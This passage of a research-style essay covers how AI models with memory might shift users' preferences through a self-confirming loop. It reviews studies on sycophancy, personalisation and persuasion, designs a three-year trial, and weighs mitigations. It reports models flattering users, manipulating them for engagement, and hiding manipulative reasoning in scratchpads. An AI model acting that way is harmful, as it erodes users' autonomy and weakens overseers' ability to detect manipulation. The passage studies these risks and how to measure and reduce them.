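Some of the most alarming figures are poor evidence about everyday use. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that reliably made models fail. They tested 18 models on these cases, in which a stored belief or trait might bias the answer to a neutral question, and the median failure rate was 97%.

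*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations instead. Over two weeks, 38 American college students sent a chatbot about 90 messages each on average. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of everyday conflicts, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" Reddit users had judged the person asking to be wrong in all ten, so a reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that person was at all at fault.

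With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time. A short memory profile of the user raised this by 45 percentage points, and the full two weeks of conversation raised it by 12. For Claude Sonnet 4, the increases were 33 points with the profile and 2 with the conversations. In both models, the profile again had more influence than the conversations it came from. Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse pattern, and GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either, so memory doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

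Part of the effect may come from the instructions rather than the memories. Jain and colleagues gave their models the profile and asked them to personalise the reply. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) used cases from the same Reddit forum but gave models an invented description of the user and no instructions on how to use it. These models offered more emotional validation, but they were no more likely to excuse the user's behaviour.

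The model's role also mattered in Kelley and Riedl's tests. Knowing about the user made models more willing to challenge the user's view of the problem when giving personal advice, but more open to the user's position in debates. An assistant that knows Nora well might therefore be better at asking whether she is really a homebody or only tired, provided she wants advice and not just agreement.

Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate explanations of political topics. A model's explanations moved closer to a student's politics when it had the student's past conversations, but only if it had guessed those politics correctly. 71% of students thought GPT-4.1 Mini's guess was at least somewhat accurate. This mirroring could become more common as an assistant learns more about its user, although two weeks of chats can't show how much more.

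All of these experiments measured what models wrote. In terms of the loop model, they are evidence that memory can tilt the suggestions, but they don't show that anyone's preferences changed in response.

### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied the people instead. Their randomised trial included 992 adults who talked to an AI model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model kept nothing between sessions, another's received summaries of the earlier sessions, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, habits and life. Fewer than 10% of those who began the sessions dropped out, at similar rates in each group.

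People rated both personalised models as clearly more tailored to them, but personalisation didn't make them feel closer to the AI. In every group, closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day and averaged about 4.2 points. Ratings of the AI's usefulness and competence also rose in all three groups, with no significant differences between them. Repeated use seems to have mattered more than being remembered, but because every group used an AI, we can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of answering the same questions every day.

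One smaller difference was in how much people revealed about themselves. The number of personal details in their messages grew by about 0.25 a session among people who talked to the model with memory, compared with 0.16 in the group without personalisation. The people in the memory group didn't describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed. If this continued, memory would lead users to reveal more, which would give the assistant more to remember. But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the average number of details over the whole trial didn't differ significantly between the groups.

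After the first session, participants with either kind of personalised model were less inclined to act on its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that participants found it presumptuous for a model to seem to know them so soon. That can't explain the result in the memory group, because the model had nothing to remember on the first day. The researchers note that the instructions to personalise may have changed the model's manner. By the end of the week, both personalised groups were also less likely than the unpersonalised group to agree that it is generally acceptable to seek advice from chatbots.

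Participants in the memory group and the group without personalisation became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Those in the group with questionnaire profiles remained about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The difference between this group and the unpersonalised group was statistically significant for experts but only marginally significant for friends.

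Akbulut and colleagues think a model with a large file of personal facts may feel more like a machine, while one that remembers yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and can more easily take a person's place. They didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't cover the model with no memory, whose users showed the same decline.

The topics could also have caused the decline. On one day, participants discussed setting boundaries and were encouraged to think about a relationship that drained them. Five days of such questions might make anyone warier of asking a friend for help, with or without an AI. A group that wrote about the same topics in a diary would have shown whether the topics were the cause.

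### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

An assistant might use what it remembers to choose arguments that suit its user. The evidence on whether this works is mixed.

Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write advertisements, political appeals and health messages to match people's personality or political outlook. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, the matched messages influenced people more than unpersonalised ones, both in how persuasive people found them and in outcomes such as how much they were willing to pay or donate.

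Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 had a statistically significant advantage over human debaters only when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as their age and politics.

Before their long follow-up described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect in a 2025 study of chatbots that discussed political issues. Akbulut and colleagues report that personalising the arguments had small effects, whether the researchers did it through prompts or through training. The model's size, its later training and the rhetorical strategy all mattered more.

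The studies made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues mainly compared the AI with human debaters, so their result combines the advantage of being an AI with the advantage of knowing the opponent. The result was significant when the AI had personal facts and not significant when it didn't, but this doesn't establish that the facts made the difference. Matz and colleagues partly measured how persuasive a message seemed, and someone can admire an advertisement that suits them without changing their mind.

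Conversation may also reduce the value of a profile. An advertiser has to guess what the reader cares about, but a chatbot can ask and respond to the answer. If Nora says that crowds put her off concerts, even an assistant that knows nothing else about her can suggest a small venue. This would help explain why profiles added little in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, though not why they seemed to help in Salvi and colleagues' debates.

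Political arguments depend heavily on facts, which may persuade people of many different personalities, while how to spend an evening is more a matter of taste. The results on advertising may therefore be a better guide to Nora's case than those on policy. But these experiments tailored messages using only a few traits or answers. An assistant that had tracked which suggestions Nora accepted over three years could tailor its messages much more precisely, and nobody has tested whether that would make it more persuasive.

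### Users settle into habits too

The user also adapts while the assistant builds up its notes. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 people who used a public website offering GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They separated what people asked for in the first message of each session from how they phrased it. In "Please could you write a poem about my cat", the poem is the task and "Please could you" is the phrasing.

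People kept finding new tasks for the AI after their phrasing had mostly settled. The curves that Zhu and colleagues fitted to the regular users imply about 14 kinds of task after 20 sessions, but only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most of the variety in phrasing had appeared within the first five sessions. Each user settled into their own style, rather than all converging on one best way to talk to the AI.

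People tended to keep their early wording. Among those who had written "please" in their first five sessions, 29% of later sessions included it, compared with 2.5% among everyone else. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of this to the early sessions themselves, and they tried to account for some people being more polite than others. But whether someone said "please" at the start is a single fact about that person, so their statistical model can't fully separate a habit formed on the website from a lifelong one. They acknowledge that the data can't establish cause.

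Switching to a new model seemed to disrupt users' routines. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the first messages to GPT-4 differed more from their recent messages than those recent messages had differed from each other. But people chose when to switch, and some may have switched because they had a new kind of task.

These habits aren't preferences, but they can affect what an assistant learns. If Nora gets used to asking for "something cosy tonight", even an assistant with no memory will give her cosy suggestions. An assistant with a memory will also count each request as further evidence for its note. By the third year, she could still be using wording she picked up when she was tired one January, but the assistant would treat it as a fresh choice every Friday.

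### From five days to three years

The five-day and four-week trials give us reason to doubt that people quickly grow more attached to an assistant that remembers them. But Akbulut and colleagues planned their trial to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. Even on the last day of that trial, the model with memory had only four earlier conversations to draw on.

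Neither trial tested whether users' preferences moved towards those the assistant attributed to them. Memory could make this shift more likely without making any single conversation more influential, because it keeps the assistant's influence in the same direction from one conversation to the next.

Suppose each week's conversation moves Nora half a point on the loop model's scale, and 4% of the accumulated effect fades every week, as in the earlier calculation. Without memory, the direction might depend on her mood that day, so she moves towards going out as often as towards staying in. After three years, she would typically be about 1.8 points from where she started. If a stored note makes every suggestion favour staying in, she would be about 12.5 points from where she started.

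After one conversation, the two assistants would have moved Nora equally far. After five, the results would differ by little more than a point, which a short trial could easily miss. The three-year figures are extrapolated from invented numbers. The real gap could be smaller, because an assistant without memory may have a consistent leaning of its own, and Nora's habitual phrasing could also keep its suggestions pointing the same way.

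Memory could also reduce the assistant's influence by helping it correct its mistakes sooner and remember wishes that conflict with Nora's habits. If she mentioned in the second year that she missed her friends, the assistant could suggest calling one the next time she asked what to do on a Friday.

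## How could preference shaping over years be measured?

All the three-year figures for Nora so far have been extrapolations, often from invented rates. To replace them with measurements, researchers would have to estimate her induced shift even though they cannot observe how she would have lived without the assistant.

Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, explain that researchers can estimate a treatment's average effect even though they can't measure its effect on any single person. If they randomly assign a large number of people to two groups, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the treatment, so the difference between their averages estimates the effect. A comparison group can therefore show what people like Nora would have preferred on average, but not what Nora herself would have preferred.

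The assistant's own records can't replace that group, because they would look the same whether it had learned Nora's tastes or shaped them.

### What a sound study needs

Researchers have to measure preferences before people start using the assistant and ask the same question later. In their three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues first asked how inclined people were to seek advice from "an AI chatbot" in general, then asked each week about the participant's own chatbot. The two questions measured different things, so the researchers couldn't use the first answer to adjust the later ones. People who have never used AI are also getting hard to find. A study could instead recruit people about to turn on memory for the first time, although their baseline would already include any effect of earlier use.

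Researchers should measure preferences outside the assistant's app. If a survey inside the app asks Nora about quiet evenings, her answer may end up in the assistant's notes. Kanwal and Tran suggest that when preferences are hidden, researchers can compare the choices people make in a fixed situation. For example, every six months, participants could visit a separate website and choose from the same eight evenings, some out and some at home, with a chance of receiving the one they picked. The menu would include concerts, which Nora's assistant rarely mentions.

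Measuring real choices matters because people's behaviour can change while their opinions of an AI stay the same. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that personalising an AI changed what people did in a decision task, with no detectable change in how they evaluated the AI, although some felt more influenced. Choices can also mislead. Nora might turn down a concert ticket only because she has nobody to go with, so the menu should offer two tickets and a questionnaire should ask what she would enjoy in company.

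In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift in people's values had almost disappeared by the next task. Researchers should therefore wait a few days after the last conversation before measuring preferences, then measure them again after several weeks without the assistant. If a change disappears during the break, it depended on continued use of the assistant.

### Experiments that could run for years

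The most direct way to test the effect of memory is to randomly assign people to an assistant with or without it, as Akbulut and colleagues did for five days and Kirk and colleagues did for four weeks. This isolates the effect of memory but not of the assistant as a whole, because even an assistant without memory may have leanings that shift both groups equally. Kirk and colleagues also checked whether the differences between groups grew from session to session. A longer trial should do the same, because a self-reinforcing loop would widen the gap, at least for a while.

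A closer test of the self-confirming loop would randomise the assistant's initial estimate of each person's tastes. Researchers could pick harmless tastes, such as novels or documentaries and walking or cycling, and toss a coin to decide which option the assistant's first note leans towards. Since the toss is unrelated to the person's actual tastes, any later tendency to match the note must come from the note. In the loop model's first example, an estimate that was 20 points too high moved Nora up by 1.25 points, so two groups whose notes were 20 points off in opposite directions would end up 2.5 points apart. Any anchor would slowly close that gap, so researchers would need to look for it in the first few months as well as after three years.

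With staggered access, everyone eventually gets the assistant, but on randomly chosen dates. People still waiting show how preferences change without it, for example because of a recession or a popular television series. Comparing them with people who already have the assistant measures the effect of access, including everything the assistant does. The comparison ends when the last group starts, so measuring a three-year effect requires some people to wait three years, and many of them will use another company's assistant in the meantime.

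Researchers could also randomise single suggestions, for example by flipping a coin each Friday to decide whether the assistant tells Nora about a concert. They would quickly learn whether a suggestion changes what she does that evening. But even if suggestions worked on a hundred Fridays, her taste might not change. Whether such effects build up into lasting differences between people is a separate problem, which *Experiments in Daily Life* (Neubauer, Koval and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically and with simulations.

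### When a company changes the assistant overnight

Companies sometimes create natural experiments by withdrawing a model or deleting a feature. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 such events from February 2023 to May 2026. The earliest well-known case is Replika, which removed erotic role-play from its companion app in February 2023 under regulatory pressure. According to Do and colleagues' summary, De Freitas and others found that users felt their companion had lost its identity, and that they mourned it and their mental health suffered, although they could still talk to it.

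Later cases changed other parts of the relationship. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. The app Chai tried limiting visible chat history to the last 14 days, and Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chat from late November 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests over GPT-4o, notes that earlier research mostly covered whole products shutting down, and that much less was known about removing one model from a service that continues.

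Do and colleagues analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of the events, from 90 days before each one to 14 days after. They used communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to estimate what would have happened without the events. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately. However, unless users had lost access altogether, they counted a change as a disruption only if there was a documented negative reaction, so some increase in distress was to be expected. The people who post after a disruption may also differ from those who posted before it.

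The bigger limitation here is that distress isn't a change in preferences. Someone can grieve for a companion that never altered their tastes. To detect an induced shift, researchers would have to check whether users' other preferences drift back once the influence stops, and two weeks is too short for that. If Nora's preference shift reversed at 2% a week, only 4% of it would be gone after two weeks.

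To learn more from these events, researchers would need a survey that was already running when they happened. A memory reset would then be especially informative. If Nora's assistant lost its notes and she slowly became keener on concerts, the notes had probably been helping to keep her at home. If the assistant wrote the same note again, that would prove little, because it would be learning from Nora as she was in the third year, when the earlier notes may already have changed her preferences.

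Some events also come with a rough comparison group. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI temporarily gave GPT-4o back to paying users after the backlash. Researchers could have compared them with users who didn't pay, though the two groups differ in more than which model they had. Character.AI's age limit allows a closer comparison, since 17-year-old users are much like 18-year-old users. But someone a week below the limit gets access back a week later, so to study a six-month loss, researchers would have to compare people at least six months apart in age.

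### What models of couples can and can't establish

When researchers can't randomise, they can borrow statistical models from research on couples. The actor–partner model predicts each member's later score from both members' earlier scores. Liu (2025), in *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads*, sets it out for pairs with different roles, such as a mentor and a novice. For a user with preference x and an assistant with picture m, it becomes:

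later x = kₓ + aₓx + pₓm + eₓ

later m = kₘ + aₘm + pₘx + eₘ

- The constants k set the general level of each score.
- The actor coefficients a show how well each side's earlier score predicts its own later one.
- The partner coefficients p show how well the other side's earlier score predicts it.
- The errors e are whatever remains, and the two may be correlated.

The loop model has this form over a single week, with pₓ equal to the susceptibility α and pₘ equal to the tracking rate β. Researchers cannot estimate both rates simply by fitting the actor–partner model to a company's data, because that model gives everyone the same constant, while in the loop model kₓ includes the pull towards x₀, which differs from person to person. Suppose the assistant has no influence, and Nora, who has always been a homebody, answers the first survey after an unusually good concert. The assistant's notes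 from the past few months reflect her usual taste better than that answer does, so they will predict her later answers, and pₓ will come out above zero.

Speyer, Ushakova and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Within × Within and Between × Within Moderation*, explain a model that deals with this problem, the random-intercept cross-lagged model. It splits each score at time t into three parts:

x(t) = μₓ(t) + Bₓ + wₓ(t)

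m(t) = μₘ(t) + Bₘ + wₘ(t)

Here μ(t) is the average across all users at that time, B is how far this user or assistant usually is from the average, and w(t) is the departure from that usual level on this occasion. B is the random intercept. The model then looks for influence only among the departures:

wₓ(t) = aₓwₓ(t − 1) + pₓwₘ(t − 1) + eₓ(t)

wₘ(t) = aₘwₘ(t − 1) + pₘwₓ(t − 1) + eₘ(t)

If pₓ is above zero and the assistant's picture leans more towards quiet evenings than usual, the user's preference tends to do the same at the next measurement. The model needs at least three rounds of measurement, and *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that small samples give unstable results with fewer than four.

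The split can change the conclusion considerably. *Spousal concordance and interdependence in depression among older adults* applied the model to couples in China, England and the United States. The stable parts of husbands' and wives' depression correlated at 0.31 to 0.52, but in the main analysis no coefficient from one spouse's departures to the other's exceeded 0.07.

Neither model proves causation. The random intercept removes differences that stay constant, but *Identifying Unmeasured Confounders in Panel Causal Models* (2025) warns that events during the study can still affect both scores. A news story that reached Alan one year and Ruth the next could do this, and so could Nora's new job. In the first week she asks for early nights, and the assistant updates its note. Her preference for staying in grows more slowly, as months of starting work at six wear her down. The note changes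 before her preference does, although the job caused both changes.

The random-intercept model could also miss a real loop. If a steady tilt moves all users towards staying in, the movement ends up in μₓ(t), where it looks like ordinary change with age. If the tilt moved each user to a new resting point before the study began, the shift is part of Bₓ. The coefficient pₓ would still show that users respond to unusual changes in the assistant's picture, but not how far the assistant had moved them in total.

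*Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* (Hait, 2026) sets out when a partner coefficient equals a causal effect. Researchers must have accounted for everything that affects both the exposure and the outcome, the effect must be the same for everyone, pairs must not influence other pairs, and every relevant combination of exposures must occur. These conditions are hard to meet with assistants, because an assistant forms its picture of the user from the user's own behaviour, and one model may learn from millions of pairs. A good assistant is also rarely far wrong, so few users at 40 will have assistants that put them at 60, and researchers need those users to see whether the user or the assistant's estimate moves.

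Adding control variables can make the estimate worse. If the assistant contributed to Nora losing touch with her friends, comparing her only with people who see their friends as rarely as she does would remove part of the effect being measured. Hait recommends first describing the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitating it as closely as the data allow. For the loop, that trial is the coin-toss experiment, which would assign the assistant's picture at random.

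The choice of statistical model also affects what a study finds. In *Application of the dyadic data analysis in behavioral medicine research*, Maroufizadeh, Hosseini and colleagues (2018) fitted three models to data from the same 141 couples. The actor–partner model linked women's anxiety to their husbands' lower marital satisfaction, while a common-fate model, in which outside causes affect both partners, linked the couple's shared anxiety to their shared satisfaction.

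### Comparing users with other people's assistants

Maroufizadeh and colleagues define members of a pair as non-independent if they are more alike, or more different, than two people from different pairs. Researchers can check this by re-pairing people at random. If husbands resemble other men's wives as much as their own, marriage does not explain the resemblance.

The same check could work for assistants, but an assistant's current estimate of a preference should match its own user best simply because it has been tracking that user. A better test compares the assistant's first note with the user's preference a year later, among people who began with the same preference. Suppose Nora and another user, Omar, both start at 50. Nora's assistant first notes 60, and a year later she is at 56. Omar's assistant first notes 40, and a year later he is at 46. On average, they are 5 points from their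 own assistant's note and 15 points from the other assistant's.

Researchers would reshuffle the assistants across thousands of users many times and see how often the random pairs match as well as the real ones. In ordinary data, a good match could still mean that the first note had picked up something the opening survey missed. Deciding the notes by coin toss would rule out this explanation, because each reshuffle would repeat the coin tosses. Re-pairing can't detect an influence that all assistants share, since a stranger's assistant would then match Nora as well as her own.

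### How many people would it take?

Small effects need large groups. For two groups of equal size, the number needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The effect size d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. Using 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). With d = 0.1, each group needs about 1,570 people. If preferences have a standard deviation of 20 points on Nora's scale, d = 0.1 would be a difference of 2 points.

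A baseline measurement reduces the required sample size, n, because researchers can account for differences that existed at the start. If the baseline and final measurements correlate at ρ, the study needs only n × (1 − ρ²) participants. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the sample, to about 800. But Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, found an average correlation of only 0.50 across 20 health trials, and it fell as the measurements got further apart. None of those trials lasted more than two years, so 0.7 is probably too high for a three-year study.

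People also drop out. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of Character.AI users, 37% remained after about a year. The table shows how many people each group would need in order to detect d = 0.1:

| Correlation with baseline | Needed at the end | Recruited if 37% remain | Recruited if 70% remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline used | 1,570 | 4,240 | 2,240 |
| 0.7 | 800 | 2,160 | 1,140 |
| 0.5 | 1,180 | 3,180 | 1,680 |

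If 37% of the remaining participants stayed each year, only 5% would be left after three years. Even with a correlation of 0.7, each group would then have to start with nearly 16,000 people. Paying people to stay and keeping several ways to contact them would be much cheaper than recruiting that many. Most of the participants Zhang and colleagues lost had left the recruitment website, so a long study shouldn't depend on one.

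Halving the effect size quadruples the required sample. Detecting an effect of 0.034, which Velez and colleagues estimated for eight weeks of hidden persuasion, would require about 13,600 people per group without a baseline measurement. If 30% of the people in the no-assistant group use another company's assistant and it affects them equally, a true difference of 0.1 would be measured as 0.07, and the required sample would roughly double.

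### What could go wrong in three years

**Measurement can change preferences.** Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that being asked about values can alter them. Someone asked every six months to choose between a concert and a film may start going to more concerts. Researchers can measure this effect by giving a random part of each group only the first and last surveys.

**Dropout can mislead even when both groups lose the same number of people.** Suppose two groups of 1,000 are each split evenly between people who prefer staying in and people who prefer going out, and nobody's preference changes. In the group with the assistant, 20% of those who prefer staying in drop out, as do 60% of those who prefer going out, perhaps because its suggestions bore them. In the comparison group, 40% of each kind drop out. Both groups lose 400 people, but 67% of those left in the assistant group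 prefer staying in, compared with 50% in the comparison group. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who stop using the assistant and count them in their original group. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 108 people who had quit Character.AI.

**The assistant will change.** Few commercial models stay available for three years. After replacing GPT-4o in ChatGPT, OpenAI ended developers' access to it in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. Researchers could run a fixed open-weight model instead, but it would soon seem outdated and people might leave. It is more realistic to let the model change for all groups on the same day and record each version. This keeps the comparison between groups fair, but the result describes a series of models rather than any one of them.

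**Simulated users can test the analysis, but they can't show how much real users' preferences shift.** A language model playing Nora has whatever susceptibility its training and instructions give it. Researchers can, however, create simulated users whose true induced shift is zero and check that their method estimates zero. In Hait's simulations of couples, a common shortcut that treats the partners' exposures as unrelated gave the wrong direction for one partner's effect on the other when the exposures were strongly linked.

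**Privacy and consent.** Nora's conversations also contain details about her friends, who never agreed to take part. The researchers don't need the conversations, so the company could send them only the notes on the chosen tastes and a count of sessions. Researchers should also take care with public posts. Do and colleagues reported only totals for whole communities because, they acknowledge, people who wrote about their grief on Reddit may not have expected researchers to analyse their posts.

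Consent is harder, because telling people which notes are random would spoil the experiment. Researchers could tell everyone in advance that some of the assistant's first notes may be wrong, without saying which. This might make participants more sceptical than ordinary users, so the trial could underestimate the effect. Akbulut and colleagues told all participants afterwards which version they had used, including those who had left early, and offered to delete their data. In a small pilot, they also found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, and they corrected this before the main trial. A three-year study would need to check for such problems throughout.

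### One complete three-year study

The following design combines these parts. Researchers recruit 10,500 adults who have never used an assistant with persistent memory, and measure their preferences twice before the start, so that one odd day doesn't distort the baseline. They cover twenty harmless tastes, the menu of evenings and a standard questionnaire on values. They then assign 3,500 people at random to each of three groups:

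- an assistant with memory
- the same assistant without memory
- no assistant from the study until it ends, with equal pay for answering the surveys

In the memory group, a coin toss decides which way the assistant's first note leans on ten of the tastes. The assistant forms its own notes on the other ten, and all notes can change as it learns. Every six months, several days after their last conversation, participants choose from the same menus on a separate website. Some receive what they picked. A random third complete only the baseline and final surveys.

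After three years, a random half of each assistant group is paid to take an eight-week break from the assistant, though anyone can decline. Everyone then answers the questions once more. An independent board reviews the results every six months and can stop the trial. The researchers publish their analysis plan in advance, and the company doesn't control the data.

If 70% of people stay in the study and the baseline has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, this is just enough to detect a true effect of 0.1, even when 30% of the third group use another assistant.

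| Comparison | Would count for the loop | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss tastes | People's outside choices move towards the random notes, and the assistant keeps those notes | The assistant corrects the notes, and choices favour neither direction |
| Memory or no memory | The difference in tastes grows between the first and third years | Any difference stays below 0.1 throughout |
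| Memory or no assistant | Users move towards the assistant's notes, or keep old tastes that the others outgrow | Both groups change in the same ways and by similar amounts |
| After the break | Most of the shift remains | Choices return almost at once to those of the group without an assistant |

The study would count against the loop only if the range of plausible effects fell entirely between −0.1 and 0.1, as it should in a study of this size if the true effect is zero. A result that is "not significant" wouldn't be enough on its own. High satisfaction and accurate notes wouldn't be evidence for or against the loop.

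The results could also be mixed. If people's preferences moved towards the random notes in the first six months, but both the notes and the preferences then returned to where they began, the assistant would have influenced its users without creating a self-confirming loop. If everyday tastes shifted but the values questionnaire showed no difference, the loop would be real but would not appear to extend to values.

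## What could keep the loop from closing?

A company could make its assistant safer without waiting for a three-year trial. In the loop model, a user's final shift is αg/c, so it shrinks if the assistant's suggestions have less tilt (g) or if the rest of the user's life anchors their preferences more strongly (c). How the assistant maintains its picture of the user also matters.

In the table, Nora starts at 50 with a weak anchor of 0.005. The tilt, susceptibility and tracking rate are the same as before, and one thing changes at a time. In the third row, one suggestion in five comes at random from the whole scale, whatever the assistant thinks she likes. The parameters are still invented, so the rows are useful only for comparison with each other.

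| Change to the loop | Shift after one year | Shift after three years | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 10.4 | 20 |
| Half the tilt | 2.2 | 5.2 | 10 |
| One suggestion in five ignores the picture | 3.2 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| The picture never updates | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4 |
| An anchor four times as strong | 3.1 | 4.7 | 5 |

The picture that never updates gives the smallest final shift, but it would be a poor safeguard because it holds Nora near where she was in the first January, even if she would have changed on her own.

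### Reducing the tilt

The most direct way to reduce the tilt is to make the assistant less sycophantic. When Nora writes "I might stay in tonight", the assistant would treat this as a passing thought rather than proof of who she is. Halving the tilt halves her shift at every point in time. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, less sycophancy also led to fewer false beliefs, but nobody has tested whether reducing sycophancy slows changes in real users' tastes.

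Companies can make such changes quickly. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists an October update that made GPT-6 flatter users less on ChatGPT's free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same.

The commercial cost is that many people like flattery, as Ibrahim and colleagues found when just over half of their participants chose the sycophantic assistant. Flattery can also hide an outdated picture. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the chance that someone uses the assistant is

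exp(−γ(1 − s)d²)

Here d is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, γ is how strongly the user reacts to that distance, and s is the level of sycophancy, from 0 to just under 1. Suppose that without sycophancy, an outdated picture would cut use to 50%. With s at 0.8, use stays at 87%, so the user has less reason to correct the assistant or leave.

Less flattery wouldn't widen a narrow set of suggestions, so a company would have to examine their range as well as their tone.

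A company can also stop rewarding the assistant for an individual's engagement, such as the time Nora spends chatting or whether she renews her subscription. Training then no longer favours an assistant that makes her easier to please. The company gives up an easy way to measure whether people like the product, and probably some revenue. But if it trains five versions without an engagement reward and then releases the one that keeps the most subscribers, it has still selected for engagement.

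### Two proposals from 2022

Researchers working on recommender systems looked for a way to keep the engagement reward while removing what a system gains by changing its users.

Carroll and colleagues, in the 2022 paper with the simulated recommenders, proposed forecasting how a system would change people before releasing it. Their forecasting model learns from records of what earlier systems offered and what users picked. It predicts each pick by estimating the user's current preferences, then applying a fixed rule for how preferences lead to choices. To test a new recommender, the researchers have it make an offer, use the model to simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat.

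They then trained a recommender with a penalty for induced shifts. Its reward gave equal weight to users' preferences at each step, their initial preferences, and their natural preferences, meaning those they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement score was 5.28, compared with 7.49 for the unpenalised long-horizon system, but it scored higher by users' initial preferences (6.21 compared with −0.08) and natural preferences (4.57 compared with −1.09).

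The improvement on the last two measures isn't surprising, since the system trained on them. The method also worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their forecasting model instead of on the simulated users, which is more encouraging. The three scores totalled 15.52 with the forecasting model and 16.05 with the simulated users. The forecasts overestimated the unpenalised system's total, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalised system.

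A company would notice a 30% fall in engagement. The penalty also discourages good changes as well as bad ones, and Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that tries to keep people's preferences static. It is harder to apply to a companion assistant, because it's hard to say what a random companion would be, whereas a recommender can choose at random from a list.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove the incentive to change people instead of penalising the change. In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person into the water and takes the short way.

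Under a path-specific objective, the robot scores each action as if the person stayed where they would have been had the robot taken some default action. Pushing the person therefore gains the robot nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way, because it starts each new decision from the actual situation.

For an assistant, the user's preferences take the place of the person on the path. The score of an action a becomes

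U(a, Z₀)

where U is the expected reward and Z₀ is the course that the user's preferences would take under the default action. Suppose that suggesting a quiet Friday makes Nora easier to please next month. That gain doesn't count, because the calculation uses the preferences she would have had without the suggestion.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a simulated news recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. The method slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did somewhat even when the recommender chose at random. The method makes a system safe only if unintended side effects are unlikely to harm people's preferences, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

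The loop model doesn't meet that condition, since Nora moves towards whatever the assistant presents. If the assistant likes soup only because of a habit left over from training, it gains nothing by changing her, and a path-specific objective gives it no reason to stop. The method also needs a good simulation of the user, because no experiment can measure these effects beyond a single step without extra assumptions.

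Neither paper tested its method on a chatbot. Williams and colleagues later tried simpler remedies on language models, filtering out harmful conversations and adding safety data, with the mixed results described earlier. They also had their trained models reason in a private scratchpad before replying. Some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but more often it was a distorted justification of whatever training had rewarded. A company therefore can't rely on catching manipulation by looking for a stated plan in a model's reasoning.

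### Keeping the assistant's picture open

If Nora can read and edit the assistant's notes, she can correct a wrong guess before it affects her much. In the loop model's example with both rates at 0.1, an estimate 20 points too high moved her by 10 points. If she had corrected it after one week, she would have moved by 2 points.

Reading notes takes time, and many people won't bother. Even if Nora reads hers, by the third year she'll agree with "prefers quiet evenings" because it has become true. Users can correct notes they recognise as mistakes, but she will no longer see this one as a mistake. Showing her the note in the first month would help, because she can still remember then that she was only tired.

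Notes could also expire. Xiang and colleagues' tests, in which memory systems often led a model to follow preferences that users had dropped, suggest that this would prevent some errors. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* gives a formula for the effect of slow updating when a person's circumstances keep changing. In the loop model's terms, the assistant multiplies the user's lag behind those circumstances by

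1 + α/β

With a susceptibility of 0.02, the assistant makes the lag 7% longer at a tracking rate of 0.3, doubles it at 0.02, and makes it eleven times as long at 0.002. Faster updating thus protects against lock-in, but it doesn't reduce the final shift that a tilt causes, because that shift, αg/c, doesn't depend on the tracking rate β. The researchers also warn that rapid updates could make the system swing back and forth, for example if one sociable weekend convinced the assistant that Nora loved parties.

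If the note expires in July and the assistant writes a new one based on her recent Fridays, it will probably write the same note again, because it suggested most of what she did on those days. To avoid this, it would need to give more weight to choices it had no part in, such as going to a concert that a colleague invited her to.

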